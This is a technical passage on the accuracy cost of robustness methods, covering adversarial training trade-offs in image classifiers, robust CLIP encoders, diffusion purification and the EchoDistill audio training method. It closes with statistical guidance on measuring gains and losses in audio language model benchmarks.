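With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of examples. Because the classifier is wrong on at most 1% of all examples, it must get at least four-fifths of the misleading ones right by following the weak features. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an ordinary example, the result looks exactly like a misleading example from the other class, so the classifier follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time and is wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the ordinary examples right. These make up 95% of the total, so the limit is 19%. Counting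 the misleading examples, which can also be attacked, doesn't raise this limit.

More training data would not help, because even the most accurate possible classifier depends on evidence that the attacker can reverse. To do this, however, the attacker has to push every weak feature in the harmful direction. If random noise moved each one up or down by 0.06, the shifts would nearly average out, and accuracy would still be 99.86%. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an unavoidable tax from training on small amounts of background noise.

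### Errors near the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs to which it gives different labels. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use it to split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change could push across the decision boundary.

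Reducing a classifier's natural error, which is its error without an attack, can increase the error that attacks add, and vice versa. Suppose an input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in strips as wide as the attacker's limit. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can push any input across a boundary, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is useless because it is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its error under attack is only 50%.

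The same paper introduces a training method called TRADES, which minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)$$

Here $f(X)$ is the classifier's score for an input, $Y$ is the correct label (+1 or −1), $X'$ is an altered version of the input, and $\phi$ is a penalty that is large when its argument is negative. The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises answers that change under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to robustness.

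Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested TRADES and ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255. The following errors are calculated from their accuracies.

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Total under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Adversarial | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
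| TRADES | 16.0% | 28.6% | 44.6% |

TRADES lowers the boundary error by another 12.9 points but raises the natural error by 3.3. The measured boundary errors are minimums, because a stronger attack might find harmful changes that this one missed.

### Losses that come from limited data

Raghunathan and colleagues object that the strong-and-weak-feature model describes photographs poorly. A change that people can't see doesn't alter the correct answer, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. They show that even when such a classifier exists, adversarial training can increase the error on unaltered inputs because the training data are limited.

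A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how. A model predicts a number as a weighted sum of three inputs, and the true weights are (2, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), whose correct answer is 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the training method chooses the smallest, (0, 0, 1). If we add a slightly altered copy, (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), whose correct answer is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 1).

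The new weights are closer to the truth for the first input but further from it for the second, which makes the predictions worse if the second input varies much more than the first. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and the average squares of the first two are 1 and 10. Adding the altered copy then raises the expected squared error from 4 to 11. The true weights have no error on either original or altered examples, so the increase comes from having too few examples to identify those weights.

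Robust self-training, the proposed remedy, uses unlabelled data. Engineers train an ordinary model and use it to label a large set of new inputs. They then train a second model to match both these labels and the original ones, and to resist attacks on both sets. In the example, the unlabelled inputs show that the second input varies a lot, so errors in its weight greatly increase the squared error. The method produces weights of about (1.82, 0.18, 1), which lower the expected squared error to 0.36.

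Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear models with noiseless labels, this method never has higher error on unaltered inputs than the ordinary model, and that attacks don't increase its error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and attacks that never change the correct answer. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
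|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The loss of accuracy on clean inputs fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both robust and ordinary training used the extra images. With weaker attacks, robust self-training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training did without the extra images. For some disturbances, robust training doesn't lower clean accuracy even without extra images. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and adding unlabelled images raised it to 95.8%.

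The effect of labelled data is less clear. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few training images and hurt it when there were many. Both findings could be right, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which, for weak attacks, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then disappears.

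The inherent part of the tax is the accuracy that a model can get only from evidence an attacker can reverse. The rest comes from limited data and from how the training method chooses among models that fit the data. On CIFAR-10, extra images removed 3.3 of the 7.9 points, so at least those 3.3 belong to the second part. The other 4.6 could belong to either. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people, who can ignore tiny changes, are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because they don't use such fragile evidence. People's robustness therefore doesn't show that a model could avoid the whole tax.

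### The trade-off in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. The fairest comparison uses only robust models for which an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture has a published accuracy.

| Images and attack limit | Robust models with an exact match | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
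| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |

Bunzel also compares each model with the best ordinary classifier of any design, which gives an average loss of 29.5 points on CIFAR-100. This overstates the loss due to robustness because the best classifiers have better architectures. Comparisons between models of the same design may understate it slightly, because some robust models had extra training data and the ordinary ImageNet scores come from older training recipes that engineers have since improved.

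The best results have improved a lot. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, from 2024, is 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate under attack. Both figures are higher than those of any robust model from Raghunathan and colleagues, though the network is much larger. The newest models that Bunzel covers are also from 2024.

Later work has made smaller improvements. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that weakening the training attacks on images already close to the decision boundary hardly affects robustness and can improve clean accuracy. Their method, RAAT, combines these weaker attacks with a term that makes the model's outputs change more smoothly between altered versions of an image. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it raised a small network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 83.69% and its accuracy under attack from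 46.74% to 47.94%.

These gains don't remove the trade-off. Wang, Ye and colleagues also list results for a version of RAAT and 11 earlier methods on a single network design, and the method with the highest clean accuracy (85.5%) has the lowest accuracy under attack (37.2%). Wang, Ding and Wang still called the trade-off "persistent" in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026). They try to reduce it by training only the 5% or so of weights that matter most for resisting attacks, but those weights also matter for clean accuracy. Setting them to zero in a robust model lowered accuracy under attack from 43.60% to 3.70% and clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%.

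### Robust encoders for images and text

CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, can get worse at many tasks, whereas a ten-class classifier has only one. CLIP turns images and phrases into embeddings and classifies a photograph by finding the phrase, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

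Two well-known methods fine-tune CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. TeCoA trains it to match each attacked image with the text for the correct label. FARE, which uses no labels, trains it to give each attacked image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the unaltered image.

FARE still loses some accuracy. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that its clean accuracy averages 59.45% over 14 collections of images, compared with 62.03% for the original CLIP. The effect varies widely between collections. Accuracy fell from 38.32% to 28.74% on one but rose slightly on two others, so a developer who tested only those two would conclude that FARE had no alignment tax.

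Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the source of the loss by replacing parts of the original CLIP with the corresponding parts of a robust version, starting from the input. When they replaced only the first layer with FARE's, accuracy under attack on one collection rose from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little.

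Adversarial training in effect built a crude denoiser into the start of FARE. The first layer became a filter that weakens fine detail, where adversarial perturbations usually lie. The attention module after it became almost insensitive to the image. Its output for a blank white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

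The deeper layers accounted for much of the unnecessary loss. FARE was trained on ImageNet, and replacing more of CLIP's deeper layers with FARE's lowered accuracy on a separate collection of flower photographs, both with and without attacks. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to ImageNet. Unlike the inherent trade-off, this loss occurs without making the model more robust.

R-Adapt leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It blurs the image slightly and adds a fixed signal to the first attention module to imitate the same module in the robust model. The version that learns this signal from about 2,000 images scored 10.8 points higher than FARE on clean images over 16 datasets, and 4.4 points higher under attack. This is good evidence that much of FARE's loss of accuracy on clean images was avoidable.

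Other successors also reduce the loss. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average clean accuracy 2.5% higher than FARE's, which narrows the gap with the original CLIP. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) trains on images with captions instead of class labels, and reports better robustness than TeCoA and a much smaller loss on clean inputs. The original CLIP still had the best clean accuracy in that paper's tests.

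### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification is a denoising front end that protects an image classifier without retraining it. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. The system first adds enough random noise to an image to drown out an attacker's changes. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the result goes to the classifier.

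The system can't detect which images an attacker has altered, so it adds noise to all of them. By the data-processing inequality, the diffusion model can't recover evidence that this noise has destroyed. Suppose a single value in an image determines its class and is either +0.5 or −0.5. The table shows the effect of adding Gaussian noise to the image, ignoring the rescaling that real systems also do. The attack has an $\ell_2$ size of 0.1.

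| Standard deviation of the added noise | Highest possible clean accuracy | Most that the attack can change the probability of any answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97.7% | 16 points |
| 0.50 | 84.1% | 8 points |

Doubling the noise halves the attacker's influence but lowers clean accuracy by 13.6 points, however good the diffusion model is. The loss should be smaller for real photographs, which usually have evidence of their class in many places. Classes that differ only in fine detail, such as similar species of bird, are most at risk. The diffusion model may also replace a lost detail with a plausible but wrong one, much as generative speech enhancers add words that nobody said.

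Purification can also fail to stop attacks. Wang, Ye and colleagues note that most early defences other than adversarial training, including input denoising, failed once attackers designed attacks specifically for them. Purification is also slow, because the diffusion model has to process every image. Nie and colleagues cite this delay as a reason to prefer methods applied before deployment.

### Learning from a copy that receives clean audio

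EchoDistill applies an idea similar to FARE's to audio. Luo and colleagues start with two identical copies of a large audio language model. One copy, called the teacher, stays frozen and receives a clean recording. The other, the student, receives the same recording with noise added, and only its weights change. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student writes several answers to a question about the noisy recording.
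2. Both copies process each answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, they calculate the probability of every possible next token from the same text but different audio.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. Correct answers earn a reward, with a bonus if the two copies' probabilities were similar. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

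The distance between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Luo and colleagues average over the tokens in an answer:

$$D = \sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Here $q(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $p(v)$ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence $D$ is 0.53. If training moves the student to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence falls to 0.03. The bonus is proportional to $e^{-D}$, so it rises from 0.59 to 0.97 of its maximum.

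Wrong answers get no bonus, so the reward doesn't encourage the student to copy the teacher's mistakes. Step 3 still pulls the student towards those mistakes because it applies to every answer. After training, the developer discards the teacher, so the finished model takes no longer to run than the original.

Luo and colleagues trained on 14,397 pairs of recordings, with ten kinds of noise at signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 30 dB. They compared EchoDistill with two versions of plain fine-tuning, which uses no teacher and trains the model to answer questions about noisy recordings correctly. The table gives Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on 3,600 questions about speech, music and other sounds.

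| Training | Noisy recordings, −10 dB | Clean recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.33% | 76.56% |
| Plain fine-tuning, version 1 | 60.31% | 76.56% |
| Plain fine-tuning, version 2 | 60.00% | 76.56% |
| EchoDistill | 62.94% | 77.56% |

EchoDistill improved accuracy by 3.61 points in noise and 1 point on clean recordings. Plain fine-tuning gained at most about one point in noise and left clean accuracy unchanged. The teacher seems to be the main reason for the difference. Training the student only to match the teacher's probabilities raised accuracy in noise to 61.15%, while training it with rewards and no teacher raised it to 59.94%.

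The student probably kept its performance on clean audio because the teacher always provides the original model's output on clean audio. The training data also include recordings at 30 dB, which are almost clean. Robust self-training and FARE likewise use the original model's output on unaltered inputs to limit how far the new model can drift from it.

The clean results are less certain than they look. It would be a surprising coincidence for two retrained models to answer exactly as many clean questions correctly as the original. On a separate test of 470 questions, the two versions of plain fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 4.04 and 4.26 percentage points, and EchoDistill lowered it by 1.91. EchoDistill's drop was only nine questions, so the larger test is better evidence about it. But plain fine-tuning may well lower clean accuracy even though the larger test didn't show it.

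The accuracy gain under noise also varies by subject and model. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy rose by 8.66 points on environmental sounds, 2.09 on speech and 0.17 on music. The other two models gained an average of 0.85 and 0.21 points across the three subjects. Luo and colleagues ran the full clean test only on Qwen2.5-Omni, the model with the largest gain.

### Milder noise and other distortions

On 1,200 of the questions, Luo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni at several noise levels.

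| Signal-to-noise ratio | Change in accuracy with EchoDistill |
|---|---|
| −10 dB | +6.00 points |
| −5 dB | +2.08 points |
| 0 dB | +1.17 points |
| 5 dB | +0.08 points |
| 10 dB | −1.25 points |

A smaller gain is expected in milder noise because there are fewer errors to correct. The loss at 10 dB is more surprising because the training data included that level, but it amounts to 15 questions and could be chance. Still, an operator whose recordings are mostly at 5 or 10 dB has little reason to use EchoDistill.

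In another experiment, Luo and colleagues asked the same 1,200 questions with the correct noisy recording, with silence, and with an unrelated recording. The results suggest that the model didn't mainly learn to recognise sounds better in noise.

| Audio | Original model | After EchoDistill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recording, −10 dB | 57.33% | 63.33% | +6.00 |
| Silence | 55.00% | 59.33% | +4.33 |
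| Unrelated recording | 52.00% | 56.92% | +4.92 |

Most of the improvement appeared even when the recording contained no useful information. The model had apparently become better at choosing plausible answers from the wording of the questions. This would also explain why the gain was largest in heavy noise, where the model has to guess most often. The trained model still uses the recording, since it was 4 points more accurate with the correct recording than with silence.

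EchoDistill's gains partly carried over to kinds of noise not in its training data, such as rain, keyboard typing and a ticking clock. Accuracy with these noises rose by 2.00 points at −10 dB and 0.78 at −5 dB, but fell by 0.33 at 0 dB.

The gains from training against added noise did not carry over to other kinds of distortion. Luo and colleagues tested echo, clipping, compression, filtering and the removal of high or low frequencies, each at three strengths. Across these 15 conditions, accuracy fell by 0.47 points on average. It fell in ten, rose in two and stayed the same in three. The average change is too small to distinguish from zero, so this is weak evidence of a loss on other tasks. But a developer who needs a model to cope with echo or poor phone lines can't rely on this training.

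## How to measure what an intervention gains and loses

Luo and colleagues found the limits of EchoDistill because they also tested it on clean recordings, in milder noise and with other distortions. If they had tested it only at −10 dB, it would have looked like an unqualified improvement. A fair test needs six comparisons, each of which prevents a particular mistake.

| Comparison | Mistake it prevents |
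|---|---|
| The same model with no intervention | Praising a method for beating others that do harm |
| Clean input | Missing the clean-input loss |
| Several severities of the target disturbance | Generalising from one level |
| Disturbances outside the target | Assuming that a gain in noise extends to echo or a bad phone line |
| Tasks outside the target | Missing the other-task loss |
| Rival methods tuned as carefully as the new one | Mistaking better tuning for a better method |

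The SEEN paper by Zhang and colleagues shows why the no-intervention baseline matters. Its main table compares SEEN with four front ends but not with untouched noisy recordings, whose full results appear only in an appendix. SEEN's 6.7-point advantage shrinks to 0.7 points when it is compared with the untouched recordings.

An intervention that helps at one noise level or on one task can hurt at another level or on another task. *RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) mixed speech with one to four background sounds, each as strong as the speech, so the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 0 to about −6 dB. The table shows the results of putting DeepFilterNet in front of Qwen2-Audio, a large audio-language model, in classroom noise.

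| Background sounds | Word error rate | Spoken maths problems | Questions about a spoken passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% → 7.7% | 62% → 44% | 78.7% → 81.3% |
| 2 | 6.5% → 14.0% | 46% → 32% | 78.3% → 77.0% |
| 3 | 10.0% → 22.5% | 33% → 21% | 75.5% → 73.5% |
| 4 | 14.6% → 32.6% | 26% → 18% | 72.5% → 72.7% |

A team that tested the denoiser only on passage questions with one background sound would have reported a gain of 2.6 points and missed an 18-point loss on maths. One misheard number ruins a calculation, but a passage probably offers several clues to its meaning.

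Tuning one method more than the others can make a comparison unfair, and this is easy to overlook because published settings seem neutral. Zhang and colleagues ran the front ends with their developers' recommended settings, but tried several values for SEEN's two settings. Developers usually choose a denoiser's settings for listening quality, and Huo and colleagues found that FRCRN helped Whisper much more at a gentler strength than at full strength. A fairer test would try the same number of settings for every method on one set of recordings and report results on another. In *AnchorPrompt*, Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026) split their data this way to test a method that inserts eight trained vectors between the recording and the question in a LALM's input. They used 20% of the recordings for training, 16% for choosing settings and 64% for the final test.

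### Signal quality, agreement and correctness

Signal-quality scores measure the quality of the sound, either by comparing it with clean speech or by predicting how listeners would rate it. Agreement scores compare a model's answers on disturbed input with its answers on clean input. Correctness scores compare its answers with the truth. Any of these scores can improve while the others get worse.

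Even a signal score designed to predict intelligibility can rise when intelligibility falls. In the listening test by de Oliveira and colleagues, people understood the noisy recordings better than the output of any enhancer, but the ESTOI formula gave the noisy recordings 56% and the enhanced ones between 71% and 74%.

GSR measures agreement and needs no answer key, so researchers can compute it on unlabelled recordings. But a model can raise its GSR by repeating its own mistakes. In this invented example, a model answers ten multiple-choice questions.

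| Question | Correct answer | Clean recording | Noisy, no intervention | Noisy, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | C | C | C | C |
| 4 | D | D | D | D |
| 5 | A | A | B | B |
| 6 | B | B | C | C |
| 7 | C | D | C | D |
| 8 | D | A | B | A |
| 9 | A | B | C | B |
| 10 | B | C | D | C |

Without the intervention, four of the noisy answers match the clean ones and five are correct. With it, eight match and four are correct, so GSR rises from 40% to 80% while accuracy falls from 50% to 40%. All four new matches are errors that the model also makes on clean audio, and one of them replaced a correct answer.

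Luo and colleagues report both GSR and accuracy for five methods on nine combinations of model and subject. GSR rose while accuracy fell in 11 of those 45 comparisons. One of the 11 was EchoDistill itself on Step-Audio-2-mini's speech questions, where GSR rose by 5.7 points and accuracy fell by 0.1.

Refusals can have the same effect. Mousavi and colleagues tested a hand-written instruction that told the model to answer "CANNOT DETERMINE" when the audio gave too little evidence. They compared its answers on noisy audio with its answers on clean audio under the same instruction. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Omni on three benchmarks.

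| Benchmark | Agreement in noise | Accuracy in noise | Refusals on clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURA | 81.0% → 81.2% | 58.8% → 52.1% | 16.2% → 24.7% |
| MMAU | 84.2% → 84.3% | 67.8% → 60.3% | 3.0% → 15.5% |
| MMAR | 76.3% → 77.5% | 46.2% → 35.6% | 14.4% → 33.4% |

The model refused more often on clean audio, and the consistency measure counts two refusals as agreement. Mousavi and colleagues point out that a system refusing every question is perfectly consistent, so they always report accuracy alongside consistency.

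GSR and clean accuracy together don't determine a model's accuracy in noise. If a model answers 77% of clean questions correctly and 71% of its noisy answers match its clean ones, its accuracy in noise could be anywhere from 48% to 94%. GSR is useful for measuring how much a disturbance changes a model's behaviour, but it can't show whether an intervention improved the answers.

### The gap-closed score

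Luo and colleagues also report how much of the damage from noise an intervention repairs. Using the earlier notation, where $A_0$ is accuracy without the intervention and $A_1$ is accuracy with it, the gap-closed score is:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{A_1(\text{noisy}) - A_0(\text{noisy})}{A_0(\text{clean}) - A_0(\text{noisy})}$$

For EchoDistill on Qwen2.5-Omni:

$$\frac{62.94 - 59.33}{76.56 - 59.33} = \frac{3.61}{17.23} \approx 21\%$$

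This shows the gain relative to the loss, since the model had lost 17 points to noise and training recovered less than 4 of them. The score becomes unstable when the gap is small. If mild noise lowers performance by only one point, a chance difference of half a point would narrow or widen the gap by half.

The gap-closed score also omits any loss on clean inputs, because $A_1(\text{clean})$ does not appear in the formula. EchoDistill raised clean accuracy to 77.56%, but the score would still be 21% if clean accuracy had fallen to 66.56%. Replacing $A_0(\text{clean})$ with $A_1(\text{clean})$ would be worse, because the ten-point loss would then raise the score to 50%. So a report has to give the change in clean accuracy alongside the gap-closed score, as Luo and colleagues' table does.

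Measuring only the drop in accuracy from clean to disturbed input has a similar fault. In another test, Luo and colleagues corrupted the part of each recording that seemed most important for the answer. The original model scored 72.13% on clean recordings and 68.30% on corrupted ones, while EchoDistill scored 70.21% and 68.09%. EchoDistill was less accurate on both kinds of recording, but it would look more robust if judged only by the drop, which was 2.1 points compared with 3.8 for the original model.

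Comparing only the drops in accuracy can also make a helpful intervention look harmful. With echo added to SAKURA's recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 8.5 points without AnchorPrompt and 9.0 with it. But AnchorPrompt had raised clean accuracy from 65.9% to 75.1%, so the model was still almost 9 points more accurate in echo with AnchorPrompt than without it.

### How many questions a test needs

Two models should answer the same questions about the same recordings. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, then cancel out, and only the changed ones contribute to the uncertainty. If an intervention changes the correctness of a share $p$ of $n$ answers, and the net change is small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy extends about this far either way:

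$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}$$

With $p$ = 10%, this is 3.6 points for 300 questions and 1.0 point for 3,600. The SEEN paper used 300 questions per subject, and its gains over no intervention were at most 1.3 points.

In noise at −10 dB, EchoDistill corrected 297 of Qwen2.5-Omni's errors and made 167 correct answers wrong. Together, these changes affected 12.9% of the 3,600 questions. The formula gives a gain of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.2, which closely matches the interval of 2.44 to 4.81 that Luo and colleagues obtained by resampling the questions. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would almost double the margin, to plus or minus 2.2. Training introduced about five new errors for every nine it fixed, which might matter to a user who relied on the old answers.

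Calculating an interval requires more care when a test reuses the same recording. Luo and colleagues tested 900 questions at three noise levels each, which gave 2,700 pairs of answers. Treating the pairs as independent would give an interval of about ±1.0 point. They instead resampled whole questions, keeping the three versions of each together, and got about ±1.4 points.

Researchers should also choose their statistical test in advance, because different tests can lead to different conclusions from the same data. On the same 900 questions at −10 dB, EchoDistill fixed 48 answers and broke 30, a gain of 2.0 points with an interval of 0.11 to 4.00. The interval excludes zero, but McNemar's test, which calculates how often a fair coin would split the 78 changed answers at least this unevenly, gave a probability of 5.35%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

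These intervals all apply to one trained model. They don't include variation between training runs, so a second run might produce a different gain or loss.

### What would support a claim of no tax

An intervention may reduce capabilities even if a test finds no significant loss. For example, if a test has 300 questions and the intervention changes 10% of the answers, a three-point drop in accuracy could often go undetected.

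An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before testing, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss they consider negligible. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, which corresponds to the usual 5% error rate in each direction. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides, they can claim equivalence. For a tax only losses matter, so the researchers can use a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, in which only the lower end of the interval has to stay within the margin.

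Suppose the margin is one point and the intervention changes 10% of answers. Even if measured accuracy doesn't change, the intervention can't pass with fewer than about 2,700 questions. For an 80% chance of passing when the true loss is zero, the test needs about 6,200 questions, or about 2,500 if only 4% of answers change. With 300 questions and 10% of answers changed, a measured loss of zero can rule out only true losses of three points or more.

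EchoDistill's clean test on Qwen2.5-Omni meets this standard. Its 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.33 points to a gain of 1.67, which excludes an average loss on those 3,600 questions. With a one-point margin, the test with echo, clipping and other distortions would fail, because its interval runs from a loss of 2.24 points to a gain of 1.31.

The choice of margin depends on the application. Two points might be acceptable for tagging a music library but not for transcribing drug doses.

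### Scoring rules that change the result

A LALM sometimes gives an answer that isn't one of the permitted options. Luo and colleagues count these invalid outputs as wrong when they calculate accuracy but exclude them from GSR, which can make a failing method look better. If 60 of 100 answers match the clean ones, GSR is 60%. If an intervention reduces the matches to 55 and makes 20 outputs invalid, GSR rises to 55 out of 80, or 69%. Keeping all 100 outputs in the denominator prevents this.

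The program that extracts a model's answers can also make mistakes. The SEEN paper lists a search pattern that matches any single letter. If the program takes the first match, it would extract T from "The answer is C". It would then count any two answers worded this way as agreeing, even if they named different options.

Refusals need their own column because they can be right or wrong. Audio Flamingo 3 chose an option for every MMAU question even when the recording was silent, and AnchorPrompt reduced that rate from 100% to 6.7%. This improvement doesn't raise ordinary accuracy, because a refusal scores zero and a guess is sometimes correct. On clean MMAR recordings, AnchorPrompt raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 8.1 points while refusals fell from 14.4% to 0.3%. Part of that gain probably came from questions the model had previously refused to answer.

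In transcription, a single repetition loop can distort the average WER. De Oliveira and colleagues' worst recording had a WER of 2,161%, which would add about three percentage points to the mean over their 676 recordings. In their listening test, capping each recording's WER at 100% raised the correlation between the base-size English Whisper model and human listeners, across the clean, noisy and enhanced conditions, from 0.50 to 0.99.

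A cap also hides how badly a recogniser failed, so the number of capped recordings should appear beside the average. Other options are the median and the match error rate, which can't exceed 100% because its denominator includes insertions. Reporting substitutions, deletions and insertions separately helps identify the cause. A rise in deletions suggests that an enhancer erased speech, while a burst of insertions suggests that the recogniser got stuck in a loop.

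Extra words in a model's output can raise its word error rate (WER) even when it transcribes the speech correctly. *AHELM* reports that Qwen2-Audio, when asked for only a transcript, sometimes began with "The speech is in English, saying". Those six words would add 60 points to the WER of a perfectly transcribed ten-word sentence. In RSA-Bench, GPT-4o-Audio had a WER of 50% on clean audiobook recordings, compared with 1.7% for Qwen3-Omni. Conversational replies may explain much of that gap, since the researchers saw models reply to recordings instead of transcribing them.

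Normalisation removes differences that don't matter, such as punctuation or "5" for "five". When de Oliveira and colleagues left punctuation in, QuartzNet and wav2vec 2.0 lost about 10 points of word accuracy because they never output punctuation. The ranking of enhancers also changed in 17% to 19% of resampled tests with those two recognisers. The same normalisation rules should therefore apply to every system, and the report should state them.

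The reference transcript also matters. If nobody has transcribed the recordings, researchers sometimes use the recogniser's own transcript of the clean audio. In the same study, this raised measured word accuracy by about two points, because a recogniser tends to repeat its own mistakes. This is another form of GSR's problem. Zolkepli's figures for calls with one speaker have a stronger version of it. They use the transcript of the unprocessed call as the reference, so leaving the audio alone would give an error rate of 0% by definition.

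### Averages that hide opposite effects

Spectral filtering raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy in noise by 2.6 points on environmental sounds but lowered it by 1.7 on speech and 0.3 on music. The average gain was only 0.2 points, which makes the filtering look as if it does nothing and hides the speech loss that an operator of a voice assistant would want to know about.

Win rates can hide even more because they ignore the size of each difference. AHELM, for example, ranks models by how often they beat one another on a scenario. If an intervention raised a model's score by a tenth of a point on four scenarios and lowered it by 20 points on a fifth, the modified model would beat the original in 80% of comparisons. Win rates are therefore a poor way to detect a tax, though they are reasonable for ranking models when scores use different scales.

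### What current audio benchmarks cover

Mousavi and colleagues note that MMAU, MMAR and SAKURA rely mainly on clean recordings and fixed prompts. Researchers who want to study disturbances have to add their own, and they make different choices.

| Tests | Tasks under disturbance | Disturbances | Interventions | Clean input with the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AHELM* | Transcription | Two kinds of noise, three levels each | None | – |
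| RSA-Bench | Six speech tasks | One to four background sounds in four settings | Four denoisers | Not tested |
| Luo and colleagues | Speech, music and other sounds | Noise at five levels, echo, clipping and others | Training, front ends, SEEN | Training only, on one LALM |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Speech, music and other sounds | Noise, silenced gaps, echo, misleading text and speech | Learned and written prompts | Three LALMs |

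AHELM covers ten aspects of performance, including emotion, bias and safety, but tests robustness only through transcription, so a model could pass that test while losing the ability to recognise a siren in the rain. RSA-Bench has more than 100,000 samples and a wider range of speech tasks, but it has no questions about music or environmental sounds, where a speech denoiser is most likely to do damage. None of the four shows how many correct answers a model loses when a denoiser processes clean audio.

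Some tests also can't detect the loss they seem to measure. AHELM includes systems that transcribe a recording and pass only the text to a language model. These systems did best on MELD's emotion questions, so a denoiser could remove most of a speaker's tone of voice with little effect on the score. They ranked in the lower half on MUStARD, a sarcasm test, so MUStARD would be a better choice for detecting that loss. An easy way to check a test is to replace its recordings with silence. Qwen2.5-Omni still answered 55% of a set of MMAU questions correctly that way, so many of those questions are poor tests for lost sound.

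Open-ended answers add another source of error because a language model usually marks them. AHELM compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on 197 answers and found that they matched on 51% and were within one point of each other on 84%. A difference of a point or two between average scores from such a judge may therefore reflect marking error, especially if the intervention changes how the model phrases its answers.

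### Reporting checklist

- Give accuracy with and without the intervention on the same clean and disturbed items.
- Include at least three severities, one disturbance outside the target, and one task that depends on sounds the intervention might remove.
- State how many settings you tried for each method, and on which recordings.
- Report correctness first. Add GSR or signal quality only beside it.
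- Put the change in clean accuracy next to any gap-closed score.
- Give the numbers of corrected and broken answers, with a paired interval.
- For a claim of no tax, state the margin you chose before the test.
- Count invalid outputs, refusals and transcripts with a WER above 100%, and publish the normalisation rules.
- Show each task and severity separately before averaging.

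## Weighing the loss against the gain

An intervention that loses two points on quiet recordings and gains ten on noisy ones may be worth using in a factory but not in a library. The choice depends on how often the disturbance occurs, who or what causes it, and how serious each error is.

### The break-even share

Let $p$ be the share of inputs that carry the targeted disturbance, $T$ the loss on ordinary inputs, and $G$ the gain on disturbed ones. The average change in accuracy is $pG - (1-p)T$, which is positive when

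$$p > \frac{T}{T+G}$$

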